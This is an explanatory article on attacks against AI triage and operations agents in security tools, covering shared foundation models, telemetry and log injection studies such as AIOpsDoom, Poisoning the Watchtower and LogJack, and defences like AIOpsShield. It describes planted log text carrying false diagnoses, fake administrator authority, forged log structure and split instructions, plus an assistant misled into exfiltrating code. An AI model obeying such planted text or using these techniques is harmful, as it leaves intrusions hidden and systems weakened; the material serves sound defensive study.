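# Attacks on the shared models and connected agents behind security tools

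## How security tools came to depend on shared models and agents

Attacks on the models and agents behind security tools are attempts to mislead, take over or disable a computer defence through the artificial intelligence it runs on. The usual setting is a security operations centre (SOC), the team and systems that watch an organisation's telemetry for attacks and respond to them. Telemetry is the logs, metrics and traces that computer systems record about their own activity, such as who logged in, which program started and what address it contacted. No team can read all of it, so detection rules pick out suspicious events and raise alerts. Analysts then close the false alarms and follow up the rest.

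Vendors now sell language models to do much of this sorting. A language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. Good ones cost so much to train that security companies often build on another company's model. A shared model is a foundation model (a large model trained for general use) that many separate products depend on. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can look things up and act as well as answer. Shared models and agents both save labour, but they also let an attacker who cannot get past a defence directly go through the systems it runs on. One weakness in those systems may affect several defences at once.

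### One alert, from log to response

Suppose someone on the internet tries to log in to a company's server by guessing account names. For each attempt, the server writes a line with the time, the source address and the username tried. The username is an attacker-controlled field, which is a part of a record whose content an outsider can choose. After many failures, one guess succeeds, an odd command follows, and a detection rule raises an alert.

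Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes how Google's agent investigates an alert. By default, the agent waits five minutes for late events to arrive. It then looks at the alert's details and stops there if the risk seems low. Otherwise, it checks addresses, domains and file fingerprints against Google's threat intelligence, searches the logs for related activity, works out which program started which, and explains command lines in plain language. It uses those findings to plan further searches. Finally, it gives a verdict (true or false positive), a confidence level, an explanation and suggested next steps. A run takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most.

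Google does not queue these investigations, and alerts beyond a limit get no automatic analysis. An attacker who can easily trigger alerts might therefore use up the limit, so that the alert that matters is not analyzed automatically. This is an inference from the design rather than a documented attack.

Ramsey and Chakravarty (2026) report in *Detecting and containing AI-powered threats with Google Security Operations agents* that the agent has investigated over 5 million alerts, replacing about 30 minutes of manual work on each. These vendor figures measure volume and speed. The article also describes a preview feature that combines agents with fixed playbooks (scripted sequences of response steps), while analysts keep control of high-impact actions.

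Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent can close an alert by itself. According to Microsoft, the agent starts when a supported alert appears. If it judges the alert a false alarm, it labels it as one and resolves it; if it judges the threat real, it leaves the incident open for an analyst. It needs permission to manage alerts and, for email cases, to read the messages. In an FAQ on an earlier set of six security agents, Microsoft says that none of them takes an irreversible action, and gives a change of alert status as an example of one that can be undone. The status can be changed back, but if an agent closes a real alert by mistake, the intruder can carry on until someone has a reason to reopen it.

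CrowdStrike, another large vendor, has its Charlotte AI send several specialised agents to work in parallel on devices, identities, cloud and network. The agents share one memory and converge on a single verdict. By default the system does not respond automatically, but customers can let it perform privileged actions (those that change a system or its security, such as blocking an address), either alone or after a person approves. CrowdStrike says its triage is over 98 per cent accurate, meaning that it agrees with the company's own expert analysts that often. This figure does not measure how well the system resists evidence written to mislead it.

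### Which models the products run on

Google's alert triage and investigation agent uses Google's own models. According to Google Cloud's *Be one step ahead with the Google SecOps Alert Triage and Investigation*, the agent consists of several sub-agents that use Gemini models on Vertex AI, Google's service for running models. Google's documentation for the agent doesn't specify the Gemini version.

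Virtualization Review's *Microsoft Security Copilot Agents* (2025) reported that Microsoft's Security Copilot, the product family that includes the triage agent, ran on one of OpenAI's latest models and that Microsoft changed the base model regularly. Microsoft refers to "sophisticated AI tools" when explaining how the triage agent reaches a verdict.

CrowdStrike has used models from several suppliers in Charlotte AI. By late 2024, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, was naming Mistral, Meta and Anthropic as providers. CrowdStrike's *Deploying the Droids* says that engineers divide the work into small tasks, compare models on each, and replace them as better ones appear. Anthropic's marketplace listing, *AI-native Cybersecurity Platform*, now describes Charlotte AI as "Powered by Claude", Anthropic's family of models, again without giving a version. CrowdStrike's product page names no model for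 the built-in agents, though customers can choose one for the agents they build themselves.

The clearest evidence that security tools share models is Anthropic's announcement *Claude Security is now in public beta*, which SiliconANGLE (2026) covered on 30 April. Anthropic lists CrowdStrike, Microsoft Security, Palo Alto Networks, SentinelOne, TrendAI and Wiz as partners that are embedding Opus 4.7 in their tools. A company that buys device protection from one of these firms and cloud security from another may have the same model behind both. The list does not show which features use the model or whether it handles live alerts.

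Customers can't learn from these statements which model version processes an alert on a given day, which model each step of an investigation calls, or what takes over when a model fails. One investigation may well use several models. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* reports that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, advises security teams to use small models for routine parsing and larger ones for complex investigations. The missing detail matters most to a buyer who pays for two products so that one can catch what the other misses. Two safeguards that share a component or a weakness can fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and this buyer can't check whether the two products are at risk of one.

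### The layers an attacker can reach

The bottom layer consists of the training data and the weights, the numbers that training sets inside a model. Someone who can alter either may plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Model files can also carry ordinary malicious code that runs when a computer loads them, a risk that Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* cites from a Cisco report. Many repositories offer little cryptographic proof of where a model came from, and subtle tampering can survive the conversions and merges that models often undergo. Customers who rent a hosted model rely on the provider to secure this layer, while those who run an open-weight model have to secure it themselves, often with limited information about the training data.

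Applications often reach a model through a model gateway, software that passes requests to one or more model providers and usually holds the access keys. Whoever controls the gateway may be able to read the telemetry in each request and change the model's answer. In March 2026, attackers put malicious code into LiteLLM, a gateway used by dozens of agent frameworks, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*. An attacker may also benefit from simply disrupting the gateway, because a triage agent that cannot reach its model cannot give a verdict.

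The next layer is the material the model reads, such as logs, emails, source code, web pages and threat reports. In indirect prompt injection, an attacker plants text in this material so that the model treats it as an instruction or as trusted advice. This is called telemetry injection when the attacker plants the text by causing a system to record it. The layer also includes stored memory. Microsoft gives the example of an analyst who tells the phishing agent that mail from a certain training company is legitimate unless its link leads to malware. The agent stores this guidance and applies it to later messages. False guidance would keep doing harm, so administrators choose who may teach the agent and can edit or delete what it has stored.

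Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to outside software and data. One MCP package, postmark-mcp, had fifteen clean versions before its publisher added a single line that leaked data. Attackers can also exploit tools that aren't malicious. In one Mandiant exercise, testers got a company's internal coding assistant to copy sensitive internal code to an outside GitHub repository that they controlled. They told the assistant it was taking part in an authorised security test and gave it a token for the repository. The assistant used permissions it legitimately held, and GitHub was an approved destination. Attackers can also get around lists of approved commands. A flaw in Cursor, a coding tool, let an attacker alter the environment in which commands ran, so that commands the tool approved automatically carried the attacker's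 code.

The last layer is other agents. One agent's output is often another's input, and the receiving agent may have more authority. In second-order prompt injection, an attacker makes one agent pass a harmful task to another that has the authority to carry it out. CrowdStrike's customers can build agents in plain language, without code, and connect agents from other companies through MCP. Making agents this easy to add and connect makes agent sprawl likely, where an organisation has more agents, permissions and connections than anyone there has listed or reviewed.

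### Instructions and evidence in one stream

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The vendor's standing instructions, the analyst's question and the log under examination all go into that sequence. OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software risks, considers this the root cause of prompt injection. According to Help Net Security's summary of OWASP's argument, there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and the rest as data.

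Ordinary software can often keep instructions separate from data. A program can send a database its command and the user's values separately, and the database will not run a value as a command. A developer can imitate this in a prompt by putting a log entry between markers and telling the model to treat it as data. But the model processes the markers, the developer's instruction and the log entry in the same way, and any of them can affect the answer. Training can make a model less likely to follow instructions planted in the text, but it does not rule this out. An injection filter, a separate classifier that inspects text before or after the main model processes it, also relies on the wording and can make mistakes.

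Even a perfect boundary between commands and data would not protect an agent from false data. For example, a log entry might describe suspicious activity as scheduled maintenance. The entry contains no command, but the agent still has to decide whether to believe it and close the alert.

Security evidence is a particularly hard case because the attacker writes so much of it. An attacker may have written the username in a failed login, the web address in a request, the name of a file, the command line on a captured machine or the comments in malicious code. When an employee reports an email as phishing, nearly everything the agent must read comes from the suspected sender. Attackers don't need to break in first, since a failed login can be enough to put their text in a log. Researchers have tested this route against operations agents. Defenders cannot simply filter out hostile text, because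 doing so may remove the evidence.

Two rules of thumb are meant to limit the damage. Simon Willison, a software developer and writer, warns of a "lethal trifecta": an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating externally can be made to leak the data. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two" allows an agent to have any two of the three without human approval. A triage agent usually starts with the first two, because its job is to read private records that can contain hostile text. Willison's test concerns data theft, but an agent with no outside connection can still undermine a defence by closing the alert that would have exposed an intruder.

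It is uncertain how often attackers succeed this way. OWASP's August 2026 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the number of recorded incidents as relatively low. Help Net Security, summarising a different OWASP report, describes prompt injection as the technique common to most agentic incidents. Both can be true, since a technique can be common among known incidents even if there are few of them, but neither statement includes a rate for SOC tools.

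### The OWASP and MITRE categories

OWASP's separate list for agents is now in its 2026 edition, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* (OWASP GenAI Security Project, 2025), dated 9 December 2025. Its categories are numbered ASI01 to ASI10, and *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) links them to incidents and attack patterns. Eight of the ten fit the layers roughly as follows.

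| Layer | What an attacker may change or misuse | Nearest OWASP categories |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and weights | The model's behaviour, or code in its files | ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities |
| Hosting and gateways | Software between the application and the model | ASI04 |
| Material the model reads | Logs, emails, code, stored lessons | ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack; ASI06 Memory & Context Poisoning |
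| Tools | Permissions, credentials, commands | ASI02 Tool Misuse; ASI03 Identity & Privilege Abuse; ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution |
| Other agents | Messages and signals between agents | ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication; ASI08 Cascading Failures |

ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, covers the risk that a person may approve an agent's harmful action because the explanation reads well. ASI10, Rogue Agents, covers harmful behaviour that may occur without an attacker. No category specifically covers separate products that fail together because they share a model. ASI08 comes closest, but it describes false signals spreading through automated pipelines, and two products that use the same model may not be connected.

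MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goal in *ATLAS* (2026). Version 2026.07 has sixteen of these goals, which it calls tactics. Defense Evasion includes getting past AI-enabled security software such as malware detectors. The entry for Lateral Movement, the spread from one system to the next, describes agents as valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than standard user accounts. ATLAS also grades individual techniques as feasible, demonstrated or realized, which helps readers avoid mistaking a laboratory result for a widespread attack. MITRE (2026) also investigated attacks involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and found that common techniques included direct and indirect prompt injection, invoking an agent's tools and changing its configuration.

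### Three questions for each case

A category gives the kind of attack. To judge how serious a particular one is, a defender also has to ask:

1. What must the attacker control?
2. What does the defensive tool trust?
3. What can the tool then do, or fail to do?

When Microsoft's agent assesses a reported phishing email, it relies on its reading of the message, along with other evidence and any stored lessons. The attacker controls the message, and anyone can send one. If the message misleads the agent, the agent can resolve the alert, leaving analysts no open incident to investigate. Compromising a gateway is harder because the attacker must first get into its software or supply chain. But the harm can spread much further, because the applications behind the gateway rely on it to handle their keys and traffic.

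The third question also affects how to interpret the attack success rate, which most experiments report. This rate is the share of trials in which the attacker achieved a stated goal, and the goal differs between studies. If an analyst reads every summary but nobody reads the closed alerts, an attack that makes a model close an alert in one trial out of ten may matter more than one that makes it misstate the alert's severity in nine out of ten.

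## False log entries that mislead an operations agent

A failed login can put an outsider's text into a log, but the text does harm only if it changes what an agent concludes or does. Researchers have tested this on agents that keep ordinary IT services running, a use of AI called AIOps (AI for IT operations). When a website goes down, an AIOps agent reads the telemetry, looks for the root cause and proposes a repair. Some agents pass the proposal to an engineer, while others make the repair themselves.

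In *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (USENIX Security 2026), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues attacked operations agents with an automated tool called AIOpsDoom. Dario Pasquini, of RSAC Labs, said in a CyberWire podcast interview, *Attack of the automated ops* (2025), that the team chose these agents because their administrator-level rights let them install software or change how a network routes its traffic.

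The attacker in the study is an outsider who can use only the application's public pages and functions. They don't know which model the agent runs on, how its owner has configured it, or which inputs the system logs.

### From a bad request to a harmful repair

One of the test applications, SocialNet, is a small social network whose users can follow one another. The attacker sends a request to follow someone but puts a sentence where the username belongs. No such user exists, so the request fails and the server logs an error that quotes the "username" in full. Developers log such input on purpose because engineers investigating an error usually want to know what caused it.

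AIOpsDoom sends many requests because the attacker can't tell in advance which ones will be recorded in the telemetry. A crawler first records the functions that a visitor can reach. A fuzzer, a program that sends malformed input to provoke errors, then puts the attacker's text into form values, cookies and the headers that describe the visitor's browser. It also requests pages that don't exist. On SocialNet, 120 requests produced 29 telemetry entries containing the text.

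The same errors trigger the alert that starts the agent. In the main experiments, the alert fired when the application returned more than 100 errors within 60 seconds. In the run that Pasquini and colleagues describe step by step, the agent listed the available metrics and checked network errors, dropped packets and memory use. It then fetched the web server's log, which contained the attacker's sentence. In it, the attacker attributed the errors to the server's poor support for encrypted connections and recommended adding a particular software source and upgrading the server. After reading the request traces, the agent reported the poor encryption support as the root cause and adopted the recommended repair. An attacker who controls the software source can put any program into the upgrade.

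The attacker's own requests caused the errors, so the metrics correctly showed a surge, and checking them would not have exposed the lie. The agent also looked up the exact version of the web server, which the planted text had not mentioned, and added it to the report. An engineer reviewing the proposal would find that this detail was correct and might trust the rest more as a result.

### Adversarial reward-hacking

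Pasquini and colleagues call this kind of text adversarial reward-hacking. Ordinary reward hacking occurs when an AI system finds a way to score well on a task without really doing it. In the CyberWire interview, Pasquini gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dust, so it drops the dust and collects it again. In the adversarial version, an attacker plants the shortcut by putting a ready-made explanation and fix in the log for an agent that has to resolve an incident.

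The text has two parts, which the paper calls the lead and the body. The lead gives a cause that fits the alert. For example, an attacker who plans to trigger page errors names something that could plausibly produce them. The body gives a repair that fits this cause but weakens the system. Attackers can often learn what software a server runs by scanning it from outside, and naming that software makes the text more believable. The repair may read like an instruction, as fixes in technical notes often do, but the text includes no command for the model to abandon its task or ignore its rules, and the agent keeps doing its job with false evidence.

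To see how much the wording mattered, the researchers replaced it with ten standard injection texts, delivered in the same way. They ran each text three times against a ReAct agent on SocialNet with GPT-4o, one of the easiest targets, and none succeeded. In 53.6 per cent of runs the agent recognised the telemetry as malicious, and in 42.9 per cent it ignored the text and diagnosed something else. The remaining runs reached the step limit.

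This comparison probably overstates the gap. Several of the ten texts were written to talk a chatbot out of its safety rules, and their appeals to fiction or role play look absurd in a server log. A command that resembled a maintenance note might have worked better.

The researchers also ran three injection filters on every line of system output that the agent received. Microsoft's Prompt Shields and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the new planted text, and DataSentinel, a research detector, caught 15 per cent. None of the three flagged a harmless line. In a longer version of the paper, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) suggest that the filters missed the text because it doesn't try to change the agent's task, and because Prompt Shields and Prompt Guard 2 were trained mainly on ordinary prose, which differs from log lines.

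### Results of the 180 trials

The trials used AIOpsLab, a Microsoft benchmark with working applications for agents to manage. Besides SocialNet, the researchers attacked an online shop called AstronomyShop and a hotel booking system called HotelReservation. They tested two types of agent. ReAct alternates between reasoning and using tools, while Flash also supervises the workflow and can take past failures into account. Each type ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

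The attacker tried to get the agent to make one of three repairs: adding a malicious software source, downgrading a service to a version with a known flaw, or weakening a setting (for example, by switching health checks to an unencrypted connection). The researchers ran each of the 36 resulting combinations five times, starting from a fresh installation.

The attack succeeded in 162 of the 180 trials, or 90 per cent. The results break down as follows.

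| Compared by | Successful trials | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SocialNet | 58 of 60 | 97% |
| AstronomyShop | 55 of 60 | 92% |
| HotelReservation | 49 of 60 | 82% |
| GPT-4o | 86 of 90 | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | 76 of 90 | 84% |
| ReAct agent | 82 of 90 | 91% |
| Flash agent | 80 of 90 | 89% |
| Downgrade a service | 56 of 60 | 93% |
| Add a software source | 53 of 60 | 88% |
| Weaken a setting | 53 of 60 | 88% |

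A trial counted as a success if the agent recommended the repair the attacker wanted, even if it didn't carry out the repair. Where an engineer must approve every repair, the 90 per cent success rate is how often bad advice reaches the engineer. The study had no human reviewers, so we don't know how often engineers would accept that advice.

Another model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged whether each repair matched. The comparison was fairly simple, and the researchers found no mistakes when they checked 20 verdicts by hand. But a model that is wrong one time in ten would still get all 20 verdicts right about 12 per cent of the time, so the reported rates could be off by a few points.

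HotelReservation was the hardest target because the attacker could get text only into its traces, and only as part of a web address. Web addresses replace spaces and many punctuation marks with codes, which garbled the message. The attack succeeded least often against the combination of Flash, GPT-4.1 and HotelReservation, but it still worked in nine of fifteen trials.

The researchers also sorted the failed runs by cause, though their breakdown covers 20 failures and the success rates imply 18. On HotelReservation, the agent wholly or partly ignored the text in six of thirteen failures, never received it in four and recognised it as malicious in three. On AstronomyShop, the text failed to reach the agent in four of five failures, because that application produces a lot of telemetry that an outsider can't influence. Across all three applications, the agents recognised the attack in only four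 of the 20 failures. In most of the others, the text didn't arrive or had little effect.

The attack doesn't depend on one type of alert. The researchers also ran Flash with GPT-4.1 on a schedule, with no alert, and the attack worked in 11 of 15 runs. When failed logins triggered the alert on SocialNet, the attack worked in all ten runs.

The trials favoured the attacker in one way: the applications had no real fault, so the only real cause the agent could find was the attack itself. During a real outage, the agent would also have evidence of the true fault, and the trials don't show whether it would still accept the planted explanation.

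### How AIOpsShield removes the text

Since the filters failed to recognise the hostile text, Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a defence that works out where an outsider's text can appear and removes whatever is there, hostile or not. It takes four steps, three of them before the agent goes into service.

1. It crawls the application and sends malformed requests, as AIOpsDoom does, but with a harmless marker string in place of the attacker's text. Engineers can add entry points that they know from the source code.
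2. It collects the logs, metrics and traces and searches them for the marker, including variants such as a base64-encoded copy. A field that contains the marker is attacker-controlled.
3. It makes a template for each affected kind of entry. For loosely structured log lines, a language model writes a pattern that separates the fixed wording from the changing values and labels each value. For strictly structured data, ordinary code derives the template.
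4. When the agent later requests telemetry or runs a command, AIOpsShield compares the output with the templates and replaces each untrusted value with a neutral name.

A shortened log line from SocialNet looks like this before and after the last step:

```
Before:  User login failure: User: [text chosen by the outsider] is not registered
After:   User login failure: User: User#12 is not registered
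```

The agent can still see that a login failed and why. AIOpsShield always gives the same value the same name, so the agent can also tell whether forty failed logins used one username or forty different ones. The original log stays intact for human investigators.

An attacker might try to write text that the pattern fails to match. To guard against this, the setup replaces the marker with five random strings containing all kinds of printable characters, and the model must write one pattern that matches them all. If the pattern fails an automatic check, the model has to try again. The researchers still advise engineers to review the patterns by hand.

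AIOpsShield produced 84 templates for SocialNet, 12 for HotelReservation and 132 for AstronomyShop. The researchers then repeated the attacks, and none succeeded.

### Does the defence depend on the test conditions?

A perfect score in this test may overstate how well the defence works, because the attack and the defence used the same crawler and fuzzer. The attack was therefore unlikely to find an entry point that the defence had missed, though a person or a better tool might. Pasquini and colleagues argue that defenders have the advantage because they can read the source code. But defenders would have to keep checking it, since developers add log messages with every release and each new message may need a new template.

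AIOpsShield's design, as described, seems to let a line that matches no template reach the agent unchanged. Templates made from telemetry may also miss text that outsiders have stored elsewhere, such as in a database profile that the agent opens with a command. By the paper's own account, AIOpsShield can't stop an attacker who poisons the agent's other inputs or installs a malicious tool.

The method also needs telemetry with a regular structure. It handled every affected entry in the three test applications, but the researchers accept that some software may write entries that no pattern can reliably split. A long error report that mixes program output with user input could be one example.

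The assumption that an agent can do without the outsider's text has the weakest support. The researchers gave Flash, running on GPT-4.1, 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, three times each with and without AIOpsShield. It completed 18 of 36 runs without AIOpsShield and 17 of 36 with it. However, the tasks involve only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and both lie in the system's own configuration. The agent also failed five of the tasks every time under both conditions, so those tasks could not show whether AIOpsShield made it perform worse.

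Other faults may depend on exactly what a user typed. If a program crashes whenever a name contains a certain character, replacing the name with "User#12" in the log hides that character from the agent.

Hiding an outsider's text does more harm in security work, where that text may be evidence. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which describes an agent that investigates intrusions into cloud systems, treats hiding a crafted string as a failure in itself. It recommends that the final report show the exact string, while the software that correlates and scores events uses only a hash of it (a fixed-length code computed from the text). This would preserve the evidence, but the paper leaves testing the proposal for future work.

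Another option is to keep the text and record where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, cite AIOpsDoom as an example of the threat and propose labelling everything an agent reads with its source and level of trust. The labels would stay with the content when the agent summarises it or stores it in memory, so a later check could detect when a proposed action is based on text from an outsider. Shah and Kathrotia have not tested this against AIOpsDoom.

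### Would a production pipeline stop the attack anyway?

One possible objection is that the test applications passed their telemetry to the agent in nearly raw form. Large organisations usually normalise theirs first, using software that sorts each entry into standard fields and may also shorten long values and escape special characters. Much of the planted text might not survive this processing.

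The results on HotelReservation give this objection some support. That application encodes web addresses, which is a simple transformation, and the attack did worse there than on the other applications, though it still succeeded in 82 per cent of trials. Pasquini and colleagues also point out that their attack, unlike older forms of log tampering, does not break the format of the log. The planted text can be an ordinary sentence inside a valid username field, so a rule that checks the format will accept it.

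A strict length limit on usernames would leave little room for an attacker to insert a false diagnosis and a repair. The same limit may be impractical for web addresses and browser descriptions, which are often legitimately long. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* recommends both shortening and escaping any field that a client supplies. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (2026) proposes cleaning each field as it enters the SIEM, the system that collects an organisation's security logs, and removing the instructions once its rules confirm an injection attempt. AIOpsDoom's text would be hard for such rules to catch, since it looks like a technical note and the filters in the trials mostly missed it.

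The AIOpsDoom trials can't settle the matter because they did not include a production pipeline. Later work, including *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026), has examined real pipelines and SOC assistants.

### Newer models

The trials used older models, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 resisted the attack more often than GPT-4o, which the researchers took as a sign that more advanced models are safer. There appears to be no published rerun of AIOpsDoom on 2026 models, so it is uncertain how far that improvement has gone.

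The closest substitute is an experiment from April 2026. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) gave eight models cloud logs and similar records containing 32 planted attacks. The models acted as debugging assistants with permission to run commands, which the test software intercepted before they could do any harm. Each model faced each attack five times. Llama 3.3 70B issued the planted command word for word in 86.2 per cent of trials, GPT-4o in 52.5 per cent, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

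The planted texts in LogJack contain exact commands, and many present them as official repair instructions. This disguise greatly affected whether the attacks worked. GPT-4o resisted one blatant override in all five trials, but in all five trials of another attack it ran a command that cited a made-up procedure number. Log formatting also hid the attacks from filters. Microsoft's Prompt Shields detected one of the 32 and Google's Model Armor detected none, although both detected the same texts outside a log.

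Sonnet scored zero on LogJack but might still be vulnerable to AIOpsDoom, because LogJack counts only word-for-word copies of the planted command, while AIOpsDoom counts any repair with the same meaning. Sonnet issued dangerous commands of its own in 19.4 per cent of the attack trials and in none of its 50 trials with harmless records, so Shah infers that the planted text influenced it. The 19.4 per cent figure is approximate because dangerous commands were identified using simple text patterns.

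Telling the models to investigate but not carry out repairs reduced word-for-word copying to below 2 per cent for every model except Llama, which still copied the command in 30 per cent of trials. This is an easy precaution for an agent that only needs to diagnose. It does less against AIOpsDoom, where the agent can do damage by recommending the wrong repair to someone who carries it out.

### Limiting what a misled agent can do

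If neither the model nor a filter can reliably catch false evidence, the remaining option is to restrict what the agent can do. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a design for agents that manage Kubernetes, software that runs applications across many machines. The design assumes that a hostile log line can give an attacker full control over which tools the agent uses and how, so protection has to come from limits outside the model. The paper does not report measured results.

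Shah suggests sorting an agent's commands by risk, letting it read freely, requiring approval for changes, and blocking changes to access rights or direct use of the command line. In AIOpsDoom, a person would then have to approve adding a software source or downgrading a service. Pasquini also recommends human confirmation for high-stakes actions, but a reviewer could still approve the repair in his own attack. The attacker chooses one that looks routine, and the agent may support it with correct details about the system, so a reviewer who sees only the agent's report has little reason to refuse. The reviewer would also need to see the log entry behind the diagnosis, where a proposed repair appears in a field meant for a username.

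## Hostile logs in the security operations centre

An operations agent can do damage because it has the rights to repair a system, but many SOC assistants only read logs and write output for an analyst, such as a label (malicious or benign), a summary or advice on what to do next. An attacker who misleads one of these assistants gains time, because the people who could stop the intrusion overlook it or look in the wrong place. Other SOC agents can block addresses or isolate machines by themselves, so planted text may make them cut off the organisation's own systems. Researchers have tested all of these outputs, and some are much easier to corrupt than others.

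### Hiding an attack from a classifier

The May 2026 study *Poisoning the Watchtower* compared labels, summaries and advice from one model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. For each task, the researchers generated 200 log entries in the style of two public datasets. Of these, 120 recorded attacks, such as attempts to slip database commands into a web request. The researchers planted text in one attacker-controlled field of each attack entry and left the other 80 entries unchanged. The model had no tools, so an attacker could change only the model's written output.

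The planted text took four forms:

- a direct command to ignore earlier instructions and call the entry benign
- a false claim of authority, in which a SOC administrator has supposedly approved the entry
- forged structure, which imitates the end of the log and then supplies a finished verdict
- a command with a prefix that makes it look like encoded data

Direct commands and fake encoding never made the model label an attack as benign. Their failure serves as a control, since it shows that the model could recognise the attacks with irrelevant text attached. False authority made the undefended classifier miss 68 per cent of the attacks, and forged structure made it miss 17 per cent.

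The researchers tried three simple defences. "Marked fields" puts each field between markers and tells the model that the contents are untrusted data. "Phrase filter" keeps the markers and adds a program that replaces suspicious phrases before the model reads them. "Fixed answers" keeps the markers but replaces the filter with a restriction on the output, which must be one of a few permitted labels or prewritten sentences. The table gives the success rates of the two forms of hostile text that worked.

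| Output | Planted text | No defence | Marked fields | Phrase filter | Fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| Label | Forged structure | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
| Summary | Forged structure | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| Advice | False authority | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| Advice | Forged structure | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

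Each rate has a margin of error of up to nine percentage points, so many of the smaller differences mean little. One larger difference is that false authority hid 15 per cent of attacks when the researchers only marked the fields, but 33 per cent when they also fixed the possible answers. They point out that this restriction takes effect only after the model has read the false claim, which explains why it doesn't help but not why it makes things worse. Perhaps the model does worse because it can only choose a label and has no way to express doubt.

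Across all tasks and all four forms of text, average attack success fell from 26.6 per cent with no defence to 11.8 per cent with fixed answers. But half of the attacks in that average rarely worked under any condition, and a competent attacker wouldn't use them. For false authority and forged structure alone, the average fell from about 51 per cent to about 24 per cent. The results also omit the error rate on the 80 harmless entries, so some of a defence's success may come from making the model more suspicious of everything.

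The researchers also built a simulated analyst from earlier published findings on prompt injection. It predicted that direct commands would hide 92 per cent of attacks from an undefended classifier, but they hid none. A SOC that tests its assistant only with well-known commands could therefore judge it safe even though a claim of authority would still fool it.

### Corrupting a summary

Summaries were the easiest output to corrupt. With no defence, forged structure succeeded in 96 per cent of cases. A summary can mislead in more ways than a label can, by omitting the attack, describing it too mildly or concluding that nobody needs to act. *Poisoning the Watchtower* reports that almost none of the corrupted summaries contained an explicit benign label, so a monitor that searched for one would have missed them. However, the paper's own example of a corrupted summary includes a statement that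 the entry was classified as benign, which suggests that this point was scored loosely.

In a larger study from July 2026, *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues built a benchmark of 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 were hostile, and ran it on three production models. The hostile entries were meant to conceal activity, create false alarms, extract information or take over the model's output. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4 per cent of the time on average. The planted text stays in storage until an analyst asks the model about the period when it was logged, which may be long after the attacker has gone.

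Karanjai and colleagues also split the text across several log entries, so that a filter checking one entry at a time found only harmless fragments. The model read the entries together and could reassemble the text. The method worked 76.4 per cent of the time.

Combining input filtering, stricter prompts and output checks reduced the attacks' success rate to 8.4 per cent. But an attacker can try more than once, and if every attempt had an independent 8.4 per cent chance, at least one of eight would succeed about half the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a defence that catches a message once will probably catch it again, so the attacker would have to vary the wording. Each attempt would also leave another suspicious entry for a person to find.

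Planted text can also direct suspicion at the wrong machine. In September 2025, Tom Neaves, a consultant at a security company, showed in LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* that text planted in a web request or a login name could make a chatbot report a false source address. He withheld a third demonstration until January 2026, when he described it in LevelBlue's *Scenario 3*. He attempted a Windows login with an instruction split between the username and domain fields. The instruction was to report a different source address, name a payroll workstation as the source, and not mention the changes. The model followed it and also reported that the login gave no domain, although that field held half of the instruction. An analyst who relied on this summary might investigate the payroll department while the real attack continued elsewhere.

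Neaves had withheld the details while he dealt with the vendor, Microsoft. The disclosure concerns Windows logging rather than any of Microsoft's AI products, and Neaves doesn't name the model that wrote the summary. Documentation he found online gave a limit of 20 characters for the username, but in his test Windows recorded 120 characters in the username and another 120 in the domain. Microsoft decided this did not meet its threshold for an immediate fix.

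Microsoft's decision is defensible, because a security log should record what an outsider typed. But it means defenders who rely on short fields to keep out planted text should measure how much those fields hold. Neaves used a bare chatbot prompt and showed one successful response for each attack, so his work shows that the trick is possible but not how often it works. Ordinary software could prevent this version of the attack by copying the address and workstation name from the log into the report, so the model doesn't have to retype them.

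### How the analyst asks the question

An analyst who asks for a quick impression may get a less reliable answer than one who asks for specific evidence. In *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at Black Hat Asia, Nakajima (2026) tested this on agents that investigate compromised computers with Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from many machines at once. The attacker, who already controlled one Windows machine, created a scheduled task with planted text in its settings. The text imitated the end of the tool's data and included an order, supposedly from a security administrator, for the agent to report that it had found no threat.

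Nakajima, of NTT DATA, ran 50 trials for each combination of four models and four ways of asking. The most formal request set out two steps and required an answer in JSON with named fields, including ones for the reasons and the suspicious tasks. The other three were increasingly casual. The table shows how often the agent hid the threat.

| Way of asking | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120B | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
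|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal request with JSON | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 100% | 34% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 100% | 96% | 72% | 34% |
| Casual question | 98% | 74% | 88% | 0% |

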